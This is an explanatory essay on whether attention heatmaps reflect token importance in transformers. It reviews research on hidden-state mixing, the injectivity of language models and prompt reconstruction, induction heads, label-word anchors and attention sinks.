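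Voita and colleagues also checked whether tokens whose hidden states are close together have the same neighbouring words. In the masked model, such matches became more common up to the second layer and less common after that. The comparison uses the words' identities, not their positions, so it is better evidence of mixing than the recovery of neighbours in BERT. Information about position faded with depth in the masked and next-token models, which supports Brunner and colleagues' argument that position alone can't explain identifiability in the upper layers.

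### What the weights of a head describe

In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) accept a local reading of attention, in which a head's weights describe how it combines the hidden states it receives. They reject a global reading, in which the weights describe how the head's output depends on the input words.

They tested both on BERT-base with 1,800 texts from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. No text had more than 64 tokens, because Brunner and colleagues had proved that in longer texts infinitely many sets of attention weights give a BERT head the same output. For each head, Pascual and colleagues calculated the normalized gradients of its output with respect to the hidden states entering the layer and with respect to the input embeddings. They correlated each set of gradients with the attention weights.

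Locally, the average Pearson correlation was above 0.85 for 90% of the heads and below 0.7 for only two. With respect to the input embeddings, it was below 0.5 for most heads after four layers, and the median head was below 0.25 in the last four layers. The median rank correlation also fell, to under 0.7 by layer 3 and under 0.25 at the last layer. For comparison, the attention weights and token shares in the "the awful film" example have a Pearson correlation of 0.14.

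Pascual and colleagues take the high local correlation as evidence that the gradient accurately measures the flow of information. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the agreement follows largely from the arithmetic, as it did for the hidden states in Meister and colleagues' test. The correlation is below 1 only because changing a hidden state also changes the weights. The correlation is a useful check, but it can't show that gradients measure content across several layers.

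The drop in correlation is more informative because the same gradient method agrees with the attention weights over one step but not over many. The layers in between must cause the drop, though not necessarily through mixing alone. A token can affect a head's output by changing the head's attention weights as well as by supplying some of the content, and the gradient includes both effects. Contributions also become more even with depth, so the correlation increasingly depends on small differences between tokens.

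In BERT's early layers, most heads give more weight to positions before the current token, and in the later layers most favour positions after it. The global reading would wrongly suggest that the later layers draw mainly on words further along in the text. After layer 4, the contributions of input words before and after the token are balanced, because the hidden states at later positions already contain information from earlier words. Pascual and colleagues write that attention maps show how heads aggregate context, "but not *what* context is in fact aggregated".

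Some heads in the first four layers keep their attention weight within one of the two sentences, and the input contributions show the same blocks. The vertical and diagonal stripes in the weights, which single out particular positions, are fainter in the contributions. Early-layer attention weights can therefore still show which sentence contributes to a hidden state when they no longer reliably show which words do. This fits with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' success at predicting the effect of deleting larger pieces of text.

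### Which words stay in place, and what later tests found

Mixing affects frequent words and function words more than rare words and content words, so an attention weight on "strategy" is a better guide to the input word at that position than a weight on "the". Brunner and colleagues found that from about layer 4 onwards, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs contribute a larger share of their own hidden states than determiners, prepositions and pronouns do. Using a different measure, Kobayashi and colleagues found that frequent words in BERT-base take in more context than rare ones, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between a token's place in the frequency list and its mixing ratio. In Voita and colleagues' next-token and translation models, the hidden states of frequent tokens also changed more from layer to layer than those of rare tokens, at least in the lower layers.

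The frequency effect was stronger in BERT-large, but it was absent or reversed in the smaller versions of BERT. The low mixing ratio was more consistent across the 32 models that Kobayashi and colleagues examined, which included 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random starting points. The ratio averaged 15% in BERT-large and 37% in BERT-tiny, the smallest version. In the middle and upper layers of BERT-base, the mask symbol had a ratio of 19% to 30%, compared with 15% to 20% for the average token. One would expect more mixing for the mask symbol because BERT has to infer the missing word from its context.

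All of these results concern BERT, its close relatives or small models from the same period. The closest thing to a later replication of the identifiability test is *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025). Li and Subramani trained classifiers to identify the base form of the word at each position ("walk" for "walked") from the hidden states of 25 models, ranging from BERT to text generators with up to 8 billion parameters.

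For English, the accuracy of Li and Subramani's linear classifier at identifying a word's base form started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell with depth in every family of models. It fell most in the group made up of BERT and the similar DeBERTa, and least in the large text generators. This agrees with Brunner and colleagues that word identity fades with depth, but BERT's upper layers appear to retain less of it than the 93% figure suggests. However, Li and Subramani's classifier had to choose among all the base forms in the data instead of the tokens of one text, and its targets contained no position information. Rare words caused most of the errors, so some of the decline may reflect the difficulty of the task rather than lost information.

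As a control, Li and Subramani gave every word form a random label and trained the same kind of classifier to predict it. At every depth, the classifiers were about as accurate on the control as on the real task, and Li and Subramani conclude that they rely on surface correlations rather than on a structured representation of base forms. The control is still useful for interpreting attention weights because it measures whether the input word can be recovered from the hidden state at its position. A classifier can predict a random label for "walked" only if the hidden state contains enough information to identify the word as "walked".

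The same classifiers were much less accurate on the outputs of attention heads. In the middle layers, they identified the word at the head's own position with an accuracy of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for the full hidden states. The skip connection appears to be mainly responsible for preserving the word's identity at each position, while attention adds information from other positions. This comparison doesn't show whether the information a head takes from a heavily weighted position represents the word there, because the classifiers were predicting the word at the receiving position.

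In the deeper layers of large text generators, the input word at each position is easier to recover from its hidden state than it is in BERT. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) describes a way to reconstruct an entire prompt from such a model's hidden states.

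## What hidden states in large language models retain of the input

This reconstruction rests on a theorem about decoder models, the transformers that generate text, in which each position sees only itself and earlier positions. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at their last token. A hidden state would then never lose the word at its position, which seems to vindicate the heatmap. But three questions about a token and a hidden state are easy to confuse, and the theorem answers only the first:

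1. Is the token recoverable, by any procedure at all?
2. Is it easily read out, for instance by a linear classifier?
3. Does the model use it, so that the output would change if this information changed and the rest of the state did not?

Suppose the hidden state at "film" in "the awful film" were the embedding of "film" plus 0.0001 times the embedding of "awful". Replacing "awful" with "superb" would change the state, so the adjective would be recoverable in exact arithmetic. But a classifier would probably miss such a small difference amid the other variation in hidden states, and the difference would hardly change the next layer's output.

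### The injectivity theorem

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Some parts of a transformer are not injective on arbitrary vectors. For example, adding the same number to every component of layer normalization's input does not change its output. But a language model only receives sequences of tokens, and there are finitely many of those up to a given length. Their hidden states are isolated points in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so two different sequences are unlikely to have exactly the same hidden state.

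The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component is a real-analytic function of the parameters, which means that a convergent power series describes it exactly near any point. The common activation function GELU qualifies, but ReLU doesn't, because its graph has a corner.
- The initial parameters come from a random distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution.
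- Training consists of finitely many gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Let r(s; θ) be the final hidden state at the last token of prompt s in a model with parameters θ. The proof fixes two different prompts, s and s′, and considers

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²,

which is zero exactly when the two prompts collide. Since D is real-analytic, it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area. A single parameter setting with D > 0 rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, one can choose parameters that reduce the last state to that token's embedding plus its position embedding. If they differ earlier, one can choose parameters that make an attention head put almost all its weight on the first token that differs. Randomly drawn parameters therefore produce a collision with probability zero.

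Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of sets with zero volume also has zero volume, the result holds for all pairs at once. To extend it to trained models, Nikolaou and colleagues show that a gradient-descent step can stretch and bend the parameter space but cannot flatten it, except on a set with zero volume. Training therefore has probability zero of reaching parameters at which two prompts collide.

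The theorem also covers a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing about language, so injectivity is not evidence that training teaches a model to preserve or use its input. A trained model also does not need to contain the attention head that the proof constructs.

Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, in models including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama-3.1-8B. They found no collisions, meaning that no two states were within 0.000001 of each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart halfway through and 0.620 apart at the last layer. The researchers then appended every possible next token to the ten prompts with the most similar states, which makes 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3-1B, and again found no collisions.

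In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found the same growth in distances in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models and attributed it to the vectors becoming longer. Relative to vector length, the separation stayed roughly constant from layer to layer, so the growing distances don't mean that deeper layers distinguish prompts better.

### Recovering a prompt one position at a time

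SIPIT, the recovery algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues propose, needs the model itself and the hidden states at every position of one layer. The state at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t, so the algorithm can work from left to right:

1. At position 1, run the model on candidate tokens until one of them produces the observed hidden state.
2. At position 2, keep that first token and try candidates for the second.
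3. Continue to the end of the prompt, always building on the tokens already found.

By the theorem, only one candidate matches at each position, so a prompt of T tokens takes at most T × |V| trials, where |V| is the vocabulary size. SIPIT uses gradients to try the most promising candidates first. It still works if the hidden states contain noise, as long as the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states.

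| Model | Prompts | Tokens recovered | Mean time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100, of 20 tokens each | 100% | 28 seconds |
| Mistral-7B, weights rounded to 4 bits | 50, of 10 tokens each | 100% | 112 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B, weights rounded to 4 bits | 50, of 10 tokens each | 100% | 549 seconds |

One in ten of the GPT-2 prompts was a random string of tokens, so SIPIT doesn't depend on the text being predictable. Trying candidates in random order also recovered every GPT-2 prompt, but took more than an hour on average. For the two larger models, SIPIT tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary.

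SIPIT uses each hidden state only to identify the token at that position, because it has already recovered the earlier tokens from the earlier states. It does not recover a prompt from the last state alone, even though the theorem guarantees this is possible in principle. Nikolaou and colleagues leave that problem to future work, although *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) describes SIPIT as if it had solved the problem.

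### One hidden state determines every earlier token

The theorem supports the usual reading of attention heatmaps in one respect. In a decoder model that meets the theorem's assumptions, the input token at every position can be recovered from the hidden state at that position, whereas the mapping trained for BERT recovered 93% of tokens.

But recoverability supports the case against heatmaps just as much. The hidden state at position t is the last state of the prompt that ends there, so it determines all the tokens from 1 to t. In "the awful film", the state at "film" determines all three words. If recoverability were enough to make a hidden state stand for a word, this state would stand for all three. A heatmap based on recoverability would have to spread the weight on a position evenly over every word up to that position.

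Any special link between a position and its own word must therefore be a matter of degree. A position's own token may be easier to read out than the earlier tokens, or it may have more influence on the output. Injectivity doesn't imply either, because it holds equally whether a hidden state is 90% its own token or 1%. It can also hold for positions whose states are nearly the same in every text, as long as they differ slightly.

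### Rounding and collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues write that if a probe or an inversion method fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is true for exact arithmetic with real numbers, but computers round numbers, which can lose information.

A hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 components. At 16 bits per component, it can take at most 2^65,536 values. The model's vocabulary contains about 128,000 tokens, so specifying a token takes about 17 bits. There are therefore more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible hidden states, and some of these prompts must produce the same hidden state. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes unlimited precision. Almost all of these prompts are gibberish, so collisions between ordinary texts could still be extremely rare.

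Von Strauss looked for collisions among 100,000 film reviews and web texts in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, which ran in 16-bit arithmetic. There were none, and rounding the hidden states to 8 bits did not produce any. Rounding them to 4 bits produced a small number, mostly in deeper layers. Von Strauss also proves that rounding cannot merge any two states in a sample if the rounding step is smaller than

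m/√d,

where m is the smallest distance between two states and d is the number of components. With the distance of 0.620 at the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the safe step is 0.620/64, or about 0.01.

Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after rounding the model's weights to 4 bits. This is a much milder test than rounding its hidden states, because the rounded weights define a slightly different model, whose hidden states can still take a vast number of values.

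Von Strauss reports that, for the pairs of prompts that are hardest to separate, the distance between the last states, divided by the number of positions at which the prompts differ, shrinks as prompts get longer. Part of this apparent loss of information may be arithmetic. Two unrelated texts differ at almost every position, so doubling their length roughly halves the ratio even if the distance between their states stays the same. Nikolaou and colleagues found that in GPT-2 the smallest distance between last states rose as short prompts got longer, then levelled off.

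### What is easy to read out

In decoder models, the input token at a hidden state's own position is hardest to recover from the middle layers. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained a linear mapping for each layer of several models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. They compared its output with the input embeddings of the whole vocabulary, while the BERT test used only those of one text. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers and lowest in roughly the middle half of the network, then partly recovered before falling again near the end. Li and Subramani had found a simpler decline with depth.

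The theorem gives no reason to expect a dip in the middle layers, because the token is equally recoverable before, during and after it. The change is in how the hidden state stores the token. Rizwan and colleagues also compared sentences with paraphrases and with sentences that use almost the same words but mean something else. In the layers where tokens were hardest to read out, a sentence's representation was most likely to be closer to that of its lookalike than to that of its paraphrase. The wording therefore still had a strong effect on the hidden states, even where the words were hard to recover with a linear mapping. But each sentence representation was either an average over all positions or the state at the last one, so this result doesn't show that each position was still dominated by its own word.

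Reconstruction can also fail because the search for the right tokens gets stuck. An older method for recovering text from hidden states returns unreadable text in the deep layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which could be mistaken for evidence that those layers have lost the input. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) instead searched first for input embeddings that reproduce the observed states at all positions, then replaced each embedding with the nearest token. They recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens from the middle layer of the same model, with an F1 score of 86.88 out of 100. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty to computation, since injectivity guarantees only one correct answer.

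These methods use the hidden states at all positions, so they don't show how much of the text can be recovered from a single state. Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rep2Text* by training a small network to convert the hidden state at a text's last position into a few embeddings, which a second language model then turns back into text. They recovered roughly half the words in Wikipedia passages of 16 tokens. Word-overlap scores, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.45 to 0.64 across models.

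Reconstruction accuracy fell as texts got longer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score was about 0.60 with 8 tokens and 0.36 with 64. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 0.46 with 16 tokens to 0.30 with 128, and stayed there with 256. The reconstructions preserved the topic better than the details. In one, a list of films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards became a list for the 80th. Depth had no consistent effect across models. Recovery was best around layers 10 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, but at layer 26 in Gemma-7B.

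The score ignores word order and gives credit for common words such as "the", so recovering "half the words" means recovering less than half the information. When Zhao and colleagues paired hidden states with unrelated texts in training, performance collapsed, so the second model wasn't just writing plausible sentences. Their results are a lower limit on what a single state reveals, because recovery improved each time they added training data. In a heatmap, a weight on the last of 16 positions therefore falls on a state from which a fairly simple method can recover many of the other words.

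Another measurement suggests that a hidden state can hold only limited information about earlier tokens. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, trained a network to compress hidden states of Llama 3.2-1B into binary digits and approximately reconstruct them. They then estimated the entropy of the digits over 262,144 texts, at each layer and at several positions from the 1st token to the 1,024th. The entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, at later positions in deeper layers. They conclude that each layer has a fixed bandwidth and an implicit context window, and that it discards or distorts whatever exceeds them.

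The rise in entropy with longer preceding text is good evidence that hidden states mix information from different tokens. Each position has only one token of its own, so the additional information must come from others. The levelling off is weaker evidence that information disappears. Distinguishing 262,144 texts takes only 18 bits, so every text can have its own hidden state even after the entropy stops rising. The compression also preserves large differences between states better than small ones, so an early token with a tiny effect would add almost nothing to the estimate. The result therefore doesn't establish that hidden states discard information, but it suggests that the tokens of a long text cannot all have a large effect on the same state.

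### Words and names made of several tokens

When a word is split into several tokens, the last token becomes hard to read out from its own hidden state at an unusually early layer. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which is a meaningful part of the word. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Each classifier predicted the token at the same position, at one of the three positions before it, or at the next one.

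At the last token of a multi-token word, accuracy in identifying the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers. The same drop occurred at the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", but not at "Star" or other tokens. The Llama-2-7b tests covered 80,606 word endings from Wikipedia and 5,063 prompts about named subjects.

Feucht and colleagues call this "erasure" and suggest that the model overwrites the pieces while it forms a representation of the whole word or name. Under the theorem, the pieces remain recoverable, so the erasure can't be literal. A state that represents "northeastern" as a unit still implies that the last piece was "astern", but a linear classifier trained to recognize "astern" across many words may not detect it. Feucht and colleagues found no sign that an imbalance in the classifiers' training data caused the effect. They tested only Llama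 models, and only in English.

Hidden states begin to combine information from several tokens in the first attention layer. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* uses only GPT-2's parameters to identify heads that join pieces of words and names. At "tarian", one head gives its highest content-based score in the whole vocabulary to "Liber". At "Jackson", another gives high scores to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". In this layer, a large weight on "Liber" is a weight on that token, but it turns the hidden state at "tarian" into one about "Libertarian", so a later weight on that position no longer refers to "tarian" alone.

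Two other papers measure how many layers this takes. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that the whole word can usually be decoded from the hidden state at its last token after three to five layers. Some words take up to 15 layers, and 23% of multi-token words never become decodable. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) instead replaces the hidden state at a word's last token, one layer at a time, and measures how much of the gap to the word's standard representation this closes. The replacement closes 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6, 19% of the way through the network, for six-token words.

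Information from more distant pieces of a word also takes longer to arrive. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* finds that when two three-token words differ only in the middle token, the process reaches the same 80% by layer 3, compared with layer 5 when the first token differs. The experiment changes the hidden state and observes what later layers do with it, so it is better evidence than a classifier's accuracy that the model works with the whole word from then on.

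In this case, mixing does little harm to a heatmap, as long as each word or name is shaded as a unit. In the upper layers, a weight on the token "astern" is best read as a weight on "northeastern". Deciding which tokens to combine is harder for names and phrases, because spaces don't show where they begin and end. Feucht and colleagues tried to find such units automatically from the drop in classifier accuracy. On Wikipedia text, only 44.9% of the sequences they found in Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names, and only 5% in Llama-3-8b. Some of the others were plausible units, such as "gold medalists", but the method isn't reliable enough to decide which tokens to combine in a heatmap.

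### What the model uses

Hidden states contain much that the current answer doesn't need. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple showed images to three models that process images and text, and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. They trained linear classifiers on the hidden states from which the models produced their one-word answers. The classifiers identified nearly everything about the scene, including the colours and number of background objects, which the questions hadn't asked about. The image positions come before the position that produces the answer, so attention must have carried these details there.

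The scores for "yes" and "no" mainly reflected things that could change the answer, such as noise in the image. But the model also assigns scores to other possible words, and the highest of these revealed the sphere's material and size. So some details irrelevant to the question slightly affected the output but not the answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues stress that a classifier's success shows only that information is available, not that the model relies on it. Whether a model "uses" a detail also depends on whether one looks at all the scores or only at the chosen word.

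Bell compared the directions in which the hidden states of different prompts differ with the directions that most affect the model's prediction. In ten models, Bell calculated the gradient of the prediction error with respect to the last state at the middle layer for a sample of texts, and found the 128 directions with the largest gradients. In Mistral-7B, whose states have 4,096 components, 128 random directions would account for about √(128/4096), or 18%, of the distance between two prompts. In all ten models, the share for the 128 directions Bell found was close to that expected of random ones. Most of the difference between prompts therefore lies in directions where a small change barely affects the prediction of the next word.

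Another of Bell's tests shows that the model's prediction depends on the same large part of the state that distinguishes prompts, even though the prediction's gradient there is small. Removing the 128 most sensitive directions from Mistral-7B's state hardly changed the predicted probabilities, with a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) of 0.06. Keeping only those directions ruined the prediction, with a divergence between 5 and 10. As with gradient-based measures of a token's contribution, low sensitivity to recoverable information doesn't mean that the information is unimportant.

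These results call for some caution. Bell used only 200 gradients for the largest models, and the 128 directions changed when Bell split the sample in half. In the GPT-2 models, removing the sensitive directions did more damage than removing all the others. However, with 2,000 gradients, two smaller recent models, TinyLlama and Phi-2, showed the same pattern as Mistral-7B.

Bell also tried to hide the prompt by adding random noise to the hidden state. None of the 1,536 kinds of Gaussian noise tested kept the prediction moderately intact while giving even moderate protection against an attacker who tries to pick the right prompt from a large set. This fits with the finding that information about the prompt and information about the prediction share much of the state. Bell separated the two better in a new model built to predict from a small part of the state, but that model was worse at predicting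 text.

Bell's tests measure how the last state affects the next word. Interpreting a heatmap depends on what an attention head takes from the hidden state at an earlier position, which the tests don't measure.

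## Positions attended to for something other than their own word

For a few attention heads, researchers have worked out both why each head attends to a position and what information it takes from there. The attention weight and the information can depend on different words because a transformer computes them separately.

### Keys and values

An attention head multiplies each hidden state by learned matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V to get a query, a key and a value. Seen from position i, the score of position j is

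s_ij = (W_Q h_i) · (W_K h_j),

apart from a constant factor. A softmax over the available positions turns the scores into weights α_ij. The head then adds

Σ_j α_ij W_O W_V h_j

to the hidden state at position i, where W_O is a fourth learned matrix.

The key and value for position j are both computed from its hidden state, h_j. The key affects how much weight position j gets, and the value determines what position i receives from it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that these two operations are separable. A head reads only a small part of each hidden state, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so W_K can pick out directions that encode a neighbouring word while W_V picks out directions that encode the position's own token.

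Elhage and colleagues studied tiny transformers with one or two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. In a one-layer model, keys and values both come from embeddings, so a heatmap is fairly easy to read correctly. But a head still computes its attention weights separately from the content it takes, and this has a visible effect. A head that raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in", because the receiving word, here "in", affects only how much weight "keep" gets and not what the head takes from it.

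### An induction head

In a two-layer model, a head in the first layer can change the keys that a head in the second layer reads. Elhage and colleagues found that their two-layer models use this mainly to continue sequences that have occurred before, and named the second-layer heads induction heads.

Take the text "Vernon Dursley said that Vernon", and treat each name as one token. The two heads work as follows:

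1. The first-layer head puts most of its weight on the previous position. At "Dursley", it adds information that amounts to "preceded by Vernon" to the hidden state, which still holds "Dursley" as well.
2. At the last "Vernon", the induction head's query matches keys that contain "preceded by Vernon". The position at "Dursley" gets the highest score and most of the weight.
3. The value at that position carries "Dursley". The head copies it to the last position, which makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word.

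Suppose a matching key scores 4 and every other position scores 0. The weight on "Dursley" is then e⁴/(e⁴ + 4), or 0.93. Changing one word at a time separates the two routes:

| Text | Weight on the second position | Word the head promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Vernon Dursley said that Vernon | 0.93 | Dursley |
| Petunia Dursley said that Vernon | 0.20 | None in particular |
| Vernon Evans said that Vernon | 0.93 | Evans |

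The head weights a position according to the word before it but moves the content of the word at that position. (When nothing matches, real induction heads put their weight on the first token instead of spreading it evenly.) A heatmap of this head correctly shows that it moves "Dursley", but doesn't show that it attends there because of the first "Vernon". Elhage and colleagues describe induction heads as an example of how attention weights can be both informative and misleading.

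Gradients can miss the first "Vernon" too. A weight α responds to a small change in its own score at a rate of α(1 − α), which is 0.06 when the weight is 0.93. If the matching key scored 10, the weight would be 0.9998 and the rate only 0.0002, although deleting the first "Vernon" would still remove the match. Elhage and colleagues suggest this as a test case for gradient methods. A gradient computed with the weights held constant, as in Jain and Wallace's test, omits the word's effect through the weights, which leave-one-out would detect.

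To check the mechanism, Elhage and colleagues ran a two-layer model on random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right positions, so they can't have relied on which words usually go together. The researchers also froze all the attention weights and removed the paths on which one head's output passes through another head's value. This had little effect on the model's predictions. So in this small model, mixing mattered far more for the keys than for the values, although the case against heatmaps usually concerns what the values contain. The researchers expect paths through several values to matter more in larger models.

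They later corrected a software error in their diagram of how the heads interact. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the weights of those two heads may reflect more than the single word before the attended position.

A follow-up paper isolates the key route. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, altered the architecture so that each key is a blend of the keys at its own position and the previous one:

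k_j′ = σ k_j + (1 − σ) k_{j−1},

where each head learns its own σ between 0 and 1. One-layer models normally get little better at predicting tokens as the preceding text grows. With the blended keys, they improved considerably. The values in such a model still come from single embeddings, so no mixing of content takes place before attention. Even so, the weight on a position can depend on the word before it.

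Olsson and colleagues also removed individual heads from trained models. In small models without feed-forward networks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit from longer context. They did not remove heads from their largest models, where the evidence that induction heads account for most of this benefit is mainly correlational.

Some induction heads in a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters do more than copy. One helps with translation by attending to the word that corresponds to the next word in an earlier version of the text in another language. Another attends to earlier lines of the same type in an invented classification task. From a line with "January bird", it attends mainly to a line with "April fish" rather than one with "grey bird", so a shared pattern affects its attention more than a shared word does. On similar problems, about 65% of its attention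 goes to the correct positions.

### Label words in few-shot prompts

In an induction head, the value holds the position's own token. In other cases, the content at an attended position comes mostly from other words. A few-shot prompt gives a language model worked examples, such as one film review followed by "Positive" and another followed by "Negative", before the case it has to classify. A heatmap often shows large weights on these label words.

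In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed that label words collect information from their examples in the early layers, and that the last position draws on that information in later layers. They tested this on the 48-layer GPT2-XL and the larger GPT-J, using classification tasks for sentiment, question type, news topic and emotion. Each prompt contained one example per class.

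To block the collection, they set the attention weights from each label word to all earlier positions to zero in five layers. They checked how often the predicted label stayed the same and how much the five most likely output words overlapped with the original five. Blocking it in the first five layers changed the output substantially. Blocking it in the last five, or isolating the same number of randomly chosen other words, had almost no effect. The results were similar when the labels had no meaningful connection to the classes, so the meaning of "Positive" or "Negative" can't be all that matters at these positions.

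The random words are an imperfect control. Cutting a position off from all earlier text may produce an abnormal hidden state, which would do more harm at a label word than at a random word if the model relies heavily on label words for any reason. The difference between early and late layers is harder to explain this way, although a late disturbance also has fewer layers to spread through.

Wang and colleagues replaced the full text of each example with hidden states computed in advance at the label words. The model ran 1.8 times as fast and its performance fell only slightly, which is further evidence that the label positions hold information about the examples.

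To test the second half of the proposal, Wang and colleagues used the attention weights from the last position to the label words to predict the model's answer. In the deeper layers, the AUC of these predictions approached 0.8 (guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1). A dark "Positive" in a heatmap of those layers is therefore a fairly good sign that the model will answer "Positive". But the weight probably doesn't measure the influence of the word "Positive" alone, because the hidden state there also reflects the example review before it.

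Changing these weights also changes the answers. Wang and colleagues multiplied the weight on each label word by a learned factor, one for each head and layer, and trained the factors on four extra examples per class. This raised average accuracy by 16.7% over ordinary few-shot prompting. GPT2-XL also tended to confuse classes whose label words had similar keys. When two keys are close, any query gives them similar scores, so the model can't easily attend to one label and not the other.

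### Punctuation and function words

Commas, full stops and words such as "the" may also be positions where information from the preceding text collects. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how well the preceding text can be reconstructed from a single position. They combined that position's hidden states from all layers into one vector and trained a copy of the language model to write out the earlier text from it. A lower reconstruction error means that more of the context can be recovered.

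Across models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, the error was lowest at determiners and punctuation and generally high at nouns. So when a model attends to a comma, it attends to a position from which a trained network can recover a relatively large amount of the earlier text. Mohankumar and colleagues had suggested something similar about punctuation in their LSTM.

Razzhigaev and colleagues then deleted such tokens from the input and measured accuracy on two benchmarks. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong places a few relevant facts within up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. "Stop words" are common function words, including articles. For the last column, GPT-4o removed only the stop words and punctuation it classified as unnecessary for the meaning. All figures are percentages.

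| Model and benchmark | Original | No punctuation | No articles | No stop words | No stop words or punctuation | Removed by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 43.0 | 41.9 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 35.1 | 40.3 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 42.3 | 41.1 | 41.3 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, BABILong | 38.8 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 33.1 | 30.7 | 36.0 |
| Mistral-7B, BABILong | 37.3 | 32.2 | 36.8 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 31.2 |

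Nearly every deletion lowers accuracy, and removing stop words does the most damage on MMLU. Razzhigaev and colleagues conclude that models often store important contextual information at these tokens.

The deletions only weakly support that conclusion. Prepositions and conjunctions carry meaning, and text without them differs from most of what the models saw in training. GPT-4o's selective removal was meant to preserve the meaning, but on BABILong it hurt Mistral-7B about as much as deleting every stop word and punctuation mark. Either GPT-4o removed more than it should have, or the scores are noisy. Articles seem to matter little on BABILong, even though determiners were among the best positions for reconstructing context.

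Deletion also removes the token and its position together, so it can't separate the loss of a comma from the loss of the information the model had collected there. Blocking attention to or from the comma, as Wang and colleagues did for label words, would separate the two. The reconstruction experiment is better evidence, although attention heads don't necessarily use the context it recovers.

### Attention sinks

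Many attention heads in large language models put much of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever it is. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. Someone who read a heatmap of these weights as a measure of word importance would conclude that the first word of nearly every text is crucial.

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), Shi, Wang and colleagues examined the hidden state at the first position. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, which doesn't add a special start marker, so the first token is an ordinary part of the text. In the first few layers, its hidden state is about as large as those at other positions. At layer 7, the normalization step and the feed-forward network together make it hundreds of times larger, which Shi and colleagues call a massive activation. The state then hardly changes through the middle layers and points in nearly the same direction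 for any input. The jump came at layer 7 for every input they tried, from about 10 tokens to over 1,000, including mathematics problems and open-ended text. In other models it came between layers 2 and 7.

In a decoder model, the hidden state at the first position depends only on its own token, so mixing can't explain why the state becomes almost independent of what that token is. In Tutek's terms, this is a vertical blockage without horizontal leakage. Small differences in the state may still identify the token, as the injectivity theorem implies, but they have little effect on the direction of the key.

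The first word has so little to do with the weight because the key k_1 is nearly the same whatever that word is. The score q_i · k_1 therefore varies almost entirely with the query at the receiving position i. A large weight on the first token is better evidence about position i, for instance that nothing else in the text matched its query, than about the first word.

Elhage and colleagues had already described positions that a head attends to when it finds no match, and noted that the values there are small. An induction head does this when there is no earlier occurrence to copy from. Because softmax weights must sum to 1, a head can't give zero weight to everything, but it can put the weight on positions whose small values add little to its output. Elhage and colleagues therefore plotted each weight multiplied by the length of the value vector. This correction, which Kobayashi and colleagues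 also proposed, makes sinks fade from the heatmap.

A sink is not useless to the model, however. Shi and colleagues set some dimensions of the first token's state to zero before it entered the attention layers, starting with the dimensions that normalization amplifies most. These are the average scores of a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on five benchmarks:

| Share of dimensions set to zero | Masking applied only when testing | Masking applied in fine-tuning too |
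|---|---|---|
| None | 64.43 | – |
| 10% | 64.91 | 64.92 |
| 70% | 64.63 | 64.88 |
| 100% | 37.89 | 62.24 |

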